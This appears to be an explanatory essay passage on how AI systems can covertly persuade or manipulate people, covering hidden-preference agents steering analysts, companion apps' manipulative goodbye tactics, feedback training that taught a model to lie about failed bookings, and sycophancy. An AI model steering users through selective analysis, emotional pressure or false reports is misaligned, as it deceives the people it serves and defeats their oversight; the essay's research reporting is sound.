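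Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that an organisation called the Midas Project found posting in favour of letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind. He may well be right, but this is his impression, and the accounts people recognise as fake are likely to be the least convincing.

One estimate that accounts for the difficulty of reaching people still gives AI an advantage. Simon cites work by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who put the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. A saving of a quarter to a half would interest campaign managers, but it is far from the superhuman persuasion that some people fear. The estimate also depends on how persuasive the conversations are, which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured in a survey experiment for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion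 Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Participants exchanged texts about immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 57% of the effect remained after five weeks.

Kalla's experiment appeared nine days after Tadepalli's essay and is better evidence for his position than anything in the essay. It ran for weeks, with participants assigned at random and free to talk about whatever they liked. But it doesn't cover campaign texts. To test those, researchers would have to choose at random which voters get the AI messages, then survey everyone, including the people who ignored the messages. Kalla and Broockman did this for human canvassing. Without such a test, vendors can't show that the conversations they count changed any minds.

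### Two cases of a million people

The reach formula lets us compare a text campaign with an assistant that argues covertly, using two invented cases of a million people each.

In the first, a campaign texts a million voters. If 1.7% reply, it has 17,000 conversations. If each conversation has the same 21-point effect as Kalla's open one, the campaign changes 17,000 × 0.21 = 3,570 people.

In the second scenario, a million people spend eight weeks using an assistant that argues covertly, as Kalla's did. The effect is 1 percentage point, so 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 people change sides. The calculation has no separate term for attention because Kalla's average already includes everyone who never raised the subject.

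The assistant has a twentieth of the effect per person but changes nearly three times as many people. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Case | Assumption | People changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text campaign | 1.7% reply, and all have a full conversation | 3,570 |
| Text campaign | 0.9% reply, as in Wisconsin | 1,890 |
| Text campaign | 1.7% reply, but only 10–20% of them have a full conversation | 360 to 710 |
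| Text campaign | 5–10% reply, as Santalucia claims | 10,500 to 21,000 |
| Assistant | 1-point effect | 10,000 |
| Assistant | Effect anywhere in the estimated interval, −3 to 5 points | −30,000 to 50,000 |

The text campaign overtakes the assistant once the reply rate passes about 4.8%. At the reply rates campaigns have recorded, the assistant is ahead if the 1-point effect is real. That effect can't be distinguished from zero, so the 10,000 figure could be zero too. A negative figure would mean that the hidden arguments annoyed people and hardened their views.

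Both cases assume that everyone starts out disagreeing with the message, as in Kalla's design. If half of each million already agreed, both figures would halve. The calculation also assumes that people who reply to a campaign text are as open to persuasion as people in a study. They may not be, because some will be supporters who want to chat or opponents who want to argue.

The change may not last either. Kalla measured the covert effect over eight weeks, but the open conversation came after that period, so its effect may have had little time to fade. If it faded as the effect of the immigration conversations did, the campaign's 3,570 would fall to about 2,000 five weeks later.

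### Controlling an assistant compared with sending messages

The difference between the two cases comes mainly from who starts the conversation. A campaign pays to interrupt people and loses more than 98% of them immediately. Users go to an assistant themselves, usually every few days, because they find it useful, so its owner doesn't need to pay for their attention or persuade them to stay.

Users also know less about who is trying to persuade them. A voter who gets a text about a candidate can guess who is behind it and what they want, and the rival campaign can text her too. Someone who asks an assistant about rents expects a neutral answer, and nobody in the conversation argues the other side. The principal directing the assistant might be the company that runs it, a government with power over that company, or an employee or intruder who can change its instructions.

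Whoever controls the instructions can alter the answers for everybody at once. The CITP Blog audit shows how abruptly an assistant's behaviour can change. Before the midterms, when users named a priority such as the cost of living and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT picked a better-matching candidate in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the vote, when they asked whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616. These recommendations were equally common with its memory of the user on and off, at 17 each. The share of its answers to these questions that cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information and whose data OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, fell from 78% before the vote to zero afterwards.

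There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to influence anyone. The vote was over, and the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the date or to questions in the past tense. But a single user could not have noticed the change. To document it, the researchers had to send identical questions through the accounts of about 160 volunteers in each round.

Wilkins reports in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds* that David Rand, who worked on the chatbot election experiments, worries that AI companies could "put a thumb on the scale". In the American experiment, about one participant in 25 changed the candidate they intended to vote for after talking to a model. The rate was one in 21 for the model that supported Kamala Harris and one in 35 for the one that supported Trump. But these participants had agreed to discuss the election, and Kalla's result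 suggests that an assistant slipping the same arguments into ordinary conversations would have much less effect.

Even a small effect might matter, because popular assistants have so many users. With 100 million users, a 1-percentage-point effect would be a million people. But a larger audience doesn't make it any more certain that the effect exists. An eight-week study of one policy also doesn't show what would happen over several years, or if an assistant leaned the same way on dozens of subjects. The effect might accumulate, or people might get used to the assistant's opinions and ignore them.

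The owner of an assistant is also in a much better position than anyone else to find out whether a hidden instruction works. With a million users, it could give the instruction to 39,000 of them, compare them with another 39,000, and detect a 1-point effect. It could then try different wordings and keep whichever worked best. Outside researchers would have to recruit that many volunteers just to establish whether there was an effect.

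## Fifty analysts and an assistant with a hidden preference

The chatbot in Kalla's experiment could argue about economic policy only when its users raised the subject. An AI agent doing a job for someone has more opportunities to influence them, because the job involves many small decisions and the person may see only the results. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert still decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

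Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption. They had 50 professional analysts do a task with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, and secretly gave the agent preferences about how to do it.

### Four choices and a coin toss

The analysts specialised in causal inference, which means working out from data whether one thing causes another. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised productivity on a fictional cooperative's farms, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the task took about an hour, and Claude Code was running the model Claude Opus 4.8.

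The analysts faced four choices that the data could not settle, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options from Anthropic's summary. OBOZ.UA, a Ukrainian news site, reports the share of analysts who went with the agent on each choice.

| Choice | Options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
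| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or only enrolled farms | 81% |

Suppose output rose from 100 to 108 units on enrolled farms and from 96 to 102 on the others. Levels adjustment compares the two groups after the programme, so it starts from a gap of 6 and then corrects for measured differences such as farm size. It assumes that no unmeasured differences matter. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed, 8 against 6, and estimates that the programme added 2 units. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the programme. The data can't fully confirm either assumption.

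For each analyst and each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and a fifth toss did the same for the recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its side, not to distort the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the tosses or the instructions.

### How often the analysts followed the agent

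On average, the analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have chosen it about half the time, because a coin toss decided which option it favoured. The share choosing a given option was 72 points higher when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other one (86% against 14%).

Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent made its case. When the agent argued for the other option, 60% of them switched, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. The coin put the agent on each side about equally often, so roughly 77% of these analysts' choices matched the agent's preference, the average of 60% and 94%. The overall figure was 86%, so it must have been even higher among analysts who had no view beforehand. Much of the agent's influence seems to have come from giving an opinion to analysts who didn't have one.

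Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices. 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This is weaker evidence that they were unaware of its influence than it looks, because someone asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reason and not its source. The other evidence is stronger. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to OBOZ.UA, the agent had influenced these people about as much as it influenced those who credited it with the leading role.

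Experts misjudged what influenced them long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listing prices of houses. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

The analysts had good reasons to listen to Claude Code. Another 11 chose to work without an agent, and they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. But the 11 had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused the difference.

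### The final recommendation

The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the recommendation itself. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the programme. With about 25 people in each group, the difference is four or five analysts.

In the researchers' main analysis, which adjusts for some characteristics of the participants, the effect was 17 points with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference made no difference, chance would still produce an effect this large about 7% of the time. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the unadjusted test gave 0.037, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and that both tests were one-sided, counting only differences in the expected direction. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The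 late registration hardly matters for a 72-point effect, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline 17-point effect.

One explanation for the weaker effect is that the analysts had already estimated the improvement in productivity by then, and could compare their estimate with the task's threshold of 3 to 4%. But that estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the rollout-or-discontinue recommendations from the options the agent had favoured alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An unplanned analysis of so few people may exaggerate the accuracy, but it suggests that the agent shaped the recommendation mostly through the earlier choices.

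### Steering a decision by doing the work

Suppose the company selling the advisory service secretly controls the agent and wants a rollout. The analyst asks the agent whether the programme works.

An agent like this will generally look at the data before deciding which analysis to report, as *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out. Four choices with two options each give 16 defensible analyses, and the agent can run them all in minutes.

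It then proposes one that favours a rollout. Say nine of the enrolled farms produce 100 tonnes each and gained 5%, while a tenth produces 2,100 tonnes and gained 1%. The average gain is 4.6% if every farm counts equally, which is above the threshold, but 2.2% if farms are weighted by production, which is below it. The agent writes the code for the equally weighted average and explains, truthfully, that it shows what a typical member gains.

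The analyst checks the code and finds no errors. She would discover the 2.2% only if she thought of the other weighting and asked for it. She compares 4.6% with the threshold and recommends a rollout under her own name. The cooperative's board sees one estimate and never learns about the other 15.

Nobody in this story makes a false claim or argues for the rollout. Turner worries about this kind of analysis, which looks sound but depends on judgement calls that its author barely considered. A careful reviewer usually checks the calculations, but that wouldn't help here.

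The experiment probably understates the danger in one way. A separate coin toss set the agent's preference on each choice, so its preferences often pushed the estimate in opposite directions, whereas a company would push all four the same way. If analysts decided on each choice independently, about 55% would follow the agent on all four (0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81), and some of the rest would still end up on the company's side. But the experiment may overstate the danger in other ways, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, they tested only one task and one model, and no real farm depended on the answer.

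### Preferences that nobody assigned

An agent can also have preferences without hidden instructions. CGR Blog's *150 Claude agents same data different results* summarises a study in which agents running two Claude models analysed the same financial data. To test market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet 4.6 agents chose autocorrelation measures, while all the Opus 4.6 agents chose variance ratios. If many research teams use the same model, their studies may agree because the model tends to choose the same method, and readers would mistake this for independent confirmation.

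Some of these preferences might benefit the agent's maker. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes a class that used Claude Code to build a "council" of models from five companies, with one model as the chairman who writes the final answer. Claude Code always made Claude the chairman. This is an anecdote and there could be an innocent reason, but few users would think to question such a default.

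Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports a more serious but unproven accusation. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude of deleting members' skin-tone preferences from Keeper's software and describing the change as a bug fix. According to his timeline, a helper agent set skin tone aside by default after another agent labelled ethnicity a "protected trait", and a shortened update for Keeper's leadership then did not mention skin tone. Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages code. Kozloski found the problem by telling a rival Google model to check for sabotage, an instruction that encourages a positive answer. Even if his timeline is right, a misapplied rule and careless reporting would explain the events at least as well as sabotage.

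### Agents that shop

Sellers have a motive to influence the agents that people shop with. Suppose you ask an agent for a quiet washing machine under $600. It finds 40, compares them and shows you three, with the first already in your basket. A manufacturer that pays the company running the agent could influence which features the agent compares, which three machines it shows, or which one goes in the basket, and every figure on your screen could still be correct. The analysts could open the data themselves, but you would have to do the search yourself to find the other 37 machines.

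In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, an assistant with a hidden goal talked more people into harmful options in hypothetical purchases than a neutral assistant did. A shopping agent might be able to manipulate a buyer just by leaving out a good option.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' real belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, with a budget of $100 per person. Each agent interviewed its owner about what to buy and sell and at what price, then haggled with the other agents and closed deals without consulting the owner again. In a parallel experiment that the participants didn't know about, some people had a stronger model than others. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the people with weaker models got worse deals and did not notice.

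All the agents in Project Deal worked for their owners. But if people can't tell from the results that their agent is bad at bargaining, they would probably also miss one that was secretly favouring a seller. Neither experiment directly tested an agent that recommended real products while a seller secretly paid for the recommendation. The analysts' behaviour suggests that such favouritism would work best when the products are about equally good, which is also when the buyer loses least. Buyers spending their own money might be more careful than analysts working on a fictional farm problem.

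If the agent completes the purchase itself, "manipulation" may be the wrong word. Manipulation weakens someone's reasoning about a choice, and here the person makes no choice except to use the agent. A purchasing manager who takes kickbacks from a supplier betrays his employer's trust, but he doesn't weaken her reasoning about suppliers, because she had left that decision to him.

### Deference or manipulation

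The analysts made the choices themselves, so they could have been manipulated. TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. This objection is fair, because both options were defensible and the agent's arguments were honest. An analyst with no strong view loses little by taking a competent colleague's suggestion, and people often do this with human consultants.

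Deferring to an adviser makes sense when the adviser's preference is evidence of which option is better. Here a coin flip determined the preference, so it was not evidence. The analysts presumably assumed that it reflected a judgement about their data, and the researchers relied on that assumption. On the hidden-influence account, that is manipulation, even though the analysts behaved sensibly, as victims of a confidence trick can.

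People could in principle learn from experience which advisers to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a model that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they trusted the model that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. When they didn't, the model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%.

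Analysts choosing between two defensible methods never get this feedback, because there is no right answer. A shopper gets a little, because she will notice if her washing machine is noisy, but she won't learn that a better one was available.

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Some further experiments could help to separate the two:

- The agent could sometimes argue for a clearly worse option. Analysts who were weighing its arguments should then stop following it. In the original experiment they had no bad options to reject.
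- The researchers could tell analysts about the coin toss once they had chosen, and let them revise. Those whom the arguments had convinced would have little reason to change their minds, since the arguments are as good as before. Those who had trusted the agent's judgement would have every reason to look again.
- The agent could make an equally strong case for both options and then state its preference. If most analysts still followed the preference, they would be deferring to the agent and not to its arguments.

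If many analysts changed their choices after learning about the coin, that would be the best evidence of manipulation, because it would show that the influence depended on what they didn't know. Some might stick to their choices out of pride, so the test could miss some manipulation.

Checking the agent is easier than checking the analysts. *Inference after coding agents* points out that an agent's choice of analysis can be replayed, unlike a human researcher's. An auditor could run the agent many times on the same data, with and without its hidden instructions, and see how much the estimates changed. The auditor would need the same model, tools and settings, and also the instructions themselves, which a seller steering its customers would not want to hand over.

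## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell conversation with chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a confidant. The companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions and paid extras, all of which tend to bring in more when people stay longer. Their interests conflict most clearly with the user's when the user wants to stop.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

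De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user says goodbye. They first checked how often this happens, since users can just close the app. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

The team then sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. For each one, GPT-4o played the user for four messages of small talk, and the researchers then sent a goodbye picked at random from a list. Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells". The researchers used a new account or conversation each time so that the app could not draw on earlier conversations. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The table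 also gives results from two later experiments, which tested five of the tactics.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies | Messages people sent after the goodbye | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Protests that you are leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | Claims to exist only for you and begs you to stay | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
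| Pressure to respond | Complains that you are going without giving an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | Mentions one more thing to tell you before you go | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Describes grabbing your arm and refuses to let you go | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as though you had not said it | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | Wishes you well, or just ends the chat | – | 0.23 | 46 |

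Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none in 200 farewells, which brings the rate across all six to 31%. De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish as a contrast because it is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. Its results show that a companion chatbot can respond to farewells without these tactics, but one app can't show that the business model makes the difference.

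If users of the five apps say goodbye as often as people did in the earlier records, they would get one of these replies in roughly 4 to 9% of conversations. The figure could differ for long-standing users, because the scripted users left after only four messages.

### What the tactics gain and cost

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then received an on-screen instruction to choose and send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

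All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was a hint that the app had one more thing to say. People who received it sent 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye, and stayed about 80 seconds longer. The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement comes from these message counts, and the ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone answered the neutral goodbye.

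Participants hadn't decided for themselves when to leave, so some may have been happy to carry on. But in 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they were going. Many stayed out of politeness. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back after 8 p.m.

Participants also rated how they had felt when Jessie replied. Those who got the hint stayed out of curiosity, while angry people wrote more messages, often to object, without staying longer. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so the ratings show which feelings went with staying but are weaker evidence that the feelings caused it. A second experiment with 1,160 people confirmed that enjoyment did not explain the effect. Among those who had chatted for 15 minutes, the hint raised curiosity from 52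 to 68 out of 100 but left the wish to continue for pleasure at about 57. The hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read and rated one goodbye from a fictional app. They found all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Restraint and emotional neglect made them much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, but the hint did neither. A company that dropped only the tactics that made users want to quit or warn others would therefore keep the hint, the most effective tactic. This experiment measured only what people said they would do with an imaginary app. The three samples total 3,458 people, but the abstract gives 3,300 and calls them all nationally representative, which the paper says only of the last two samples.

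### How training on approval can teach manipulation

De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the clingy goodbyes come from. Developers may have asked for them. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and some may have wanted a possessive lover. Or the behaviour may have come from training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training could produce manipulation that nobody requested. They took a small language model, Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

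1. The model talks to thousands of simulated users, played by other language models.
2. The simulated users rate its replies, much as people press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. Training makes replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks to the users again, and the cycle continues until the ratings stop rising.

A model's replies vary at random, so in any round of training a few are slightly more indulgent than the rest. If users reward those, the next version is more indulgent on average, and its most indulgent replies go further. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like chats, the model came to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing, the model lied that the booking had gone through, because users rated it lower for admitting the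 error.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most users sensible and only a few "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice.

Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 approve of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that is always honest pleases 98, and one that always encourages pleases two. A model that can tell the users apart pleases all 100, so training keeps favouring it. In the experiments, the model picked up cues from background information supplied with each conversation, which sometimes described the user as gullible or dependent. The targeting still emerged when the descriptions left out these traits. A companion app that remembers its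 users would have plenty of similar cues.

Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy chats. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to talking users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on those tests.

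No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the rules for how gameable users gave ratings. The study is therefore strong evidence of what this kind of training does when feedback is exploitable, but it doesn't show how many real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority is enough for training to have this effect.

The same process could produce goodbyes that discourage users from leaving. A company might reward replies that keep a conversation going, as Xiaoice's designers did when they optimised for turns per session. In the Jessie experiment, a goodbye that hinted at one more thing drew about 15 times as many messages as the neutral one. Training on that score would strongly favour the hint, even if nobody at the company had thought about farewells. There is no public evidence that this happened at any of the audited apps.

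### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users to an unsettling degree. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning undeserved agreement or praise. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

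The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings. None of its pre-release checks tested for flattery. In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

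This resembles the simulations in that approval rewarded behaviour the company didn't want, and the usual tests missed it. But OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so user ratings may not have been the main cause. OpenAI also didn't report that the model had singled out vulnerable users.

### What flattery does to judgement

AI models continued to flatter users after one update was withdrawn. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models found no fault in 51% of cases.

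In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. But they trusted the model more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on such ratings would make it more flattering.

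Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging models, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging model were more likely to cite objective advice.

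The harm to judgement is less certain. When Ibrahim's team compared flattering and neutral models in single conversations with 1,099 people, the flattering model did not make them blame the other party more or consider that person's view less. The two teams asked different questions and used different comparisons. In another of Cheng's experiments, which used invented disputes, the non-flattering reply took the forum's side against the user. Some of the difference between the two replies' effects may therefore come from criticism making people humbler, rather than flattery making them surer of themselves.

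*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model of an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary person who adjusts every belief exactly as probability theory requires. Even this person can become confident of something false after talking to a flattering chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to facts doesn't fully prevent this, presumably because it can still choose the true facts that suit the user, much as the bank's assistant left out the fee. Warning the user about flattery doesn't fully prevent it either. Because the result comes from a model, it shows that careful people could be misled but not how often they are.

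### Loneliness and attachment over several weeks

People turn to companion chatbots for comfort, and many get it in the short run. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Participants felt this relief each day for a week, but it did not accumulate. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

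Trials lasting several weeks have given mixed results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers gave some students a wellness companion app for six weeks. Loneliness fell among all the students over the term, but it fell faster among those with the app, who also reported more positive feelings and no change in negative ones. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats on Replika with three weeks of word games. According to De Freitas, this trial of 183 people found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a month later the word games had proved more habit-forming. He also cites an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

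*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Loneliness fell very slightly, but every participant used the chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused the drop. The people who used it most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it than the others, even after adjusting for their starting levels. However, participants chose how much to use it, so something else in their lives may have caused both the heavier use and the worse outcomes.

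Varying how warm the chatbot is provides a better test of the design itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it friendlier or more distant by set amounts. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the relationship, while the most distant was cold and formal.

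In the first session, participants found the warm versions of the model 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants grew sadder when conversations ended, and over the month this sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. Among those who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

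The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health compared with the cold ones. The estimated effect was zero, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations on either side, which rules out even a modest benefit or harm. But the participants were ordinary adults on a fixed schedule, and a lonely person who talks to a companion for hours might react differently.

Flattery may also change how people feel about their friends. Ibrahim's team assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging model every other day for three weeks, or to use no model. People who used the flattering model rated their real social lives slightly less satisfying than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), though they saw other people just as much. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the model for advice as to ask friends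 and family.

Even a chatbot that doesn't act as a companion can take up time or fill needs that would otherwise involve other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Those blocked for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some asked friends and colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to ChatGPT. Their mood and general well-being did not improve. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they regained access, though only 442 people answered that survey.

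None of these trials was designed to look for rare, severe harm, and most lasted a month or less. For ordinary users, they suggest small effects in both directions.

### Where emotional design becomes manipulation

People can become attached to a chatbot without being manipulated. De Freitas would not try to prevent attachment, since it can do people good. He would keep the features that offer comfort, such as constant availability and sympathetic replies, and remove those that make users feel responsible for the chatbot. In his view, simulated distress at a goodbye appeals to the instinct to look after someone who is suffering. He predicts that it will be more effective at keeping people from leaving as they grow more attached, but nobody has tested this. Guilt did not explain the results of the Jessie experiment, but participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

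A plea such as "I need you" from a chatbot with no needs is clearly deceptive, because it causes a false belief. On Noggle's account, it is also manipulative, because it produces an emotion that doesn't fit the situation: nobody suffers when the user logs off. The hidden-influence account is harder to apply, since the user can see the plea, as the daughter could see her father's guilt trip. But the user may not see that the plea makes money for the company, or that training selected it because it keeps people from leaving.

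Hinting at one more thing to say is harder to judge, because friends do it at the door and novelists do it at the ends of chapters. The chatbot is deceiving the user if it has nothing to add. Even when it does, the hint kept people in the conversation without making them enjoy it more, which is the best evidence against it. This suggests the method was chosen because it delays people, which is what Klenk means by indifference.

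Flattery can weaken judgement without containing a false statement. You can learn something about your behaviour from the praise of a friend who sometimes disagrees with you, but not from the praise of a chatbot that would have approved whatever you did. This does little harm to someone who wants only comfort after a bad day and knows she is getting it. But someone deciding whether to apologise to her sister is relying on the chatbot's approval as evidence, and it has made her less able to think the matter through.

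Warmth is the least clear case, because people choose a friendly companion knowing that it is friendly. In Kirk's trial, a moderately warm model was the most engaging, and people became most attached to it. A company trying to make its users dependent would therefore choose much the same level of warmth as one that gave people what they liked, and nobody could tell the two apart by talking to their chatbots. An outsider would have to know what each company measured, and whether it changed the level of warmth when it learned that users were becoming dependent without benefiting.

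## Romance scams run by a language model

Unlike users of a companion app, who know that they are talking to a program, the victim of a romance scam believes that the person on the other end is real, and the scammer wants the victim's savings. The US Federal Trade Commission received more than 70,000 reports of romance scams in 2025, with losses of $1.47 billion, according to the investigative journalists' consortium ICIJ (2026). That is about $21,000 per report.

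In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks or months becoming someone's friend or partner, then talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal gangs run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked workers type the messages under threat of violence. Most of the work is friendly conversation by text, which language models do well.

### Contact, trust and extraction

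Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025 to find out how much of this work a model could take over (*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025). Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers divide the scam into three stages.

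In the contact stage, workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number or using a dating profile. They ask about each person's job, family and investing experience, and drop anyone who seems poor or wary. They then move promising targets to an encrypted app, where the dating site's moderators can't see the messages.

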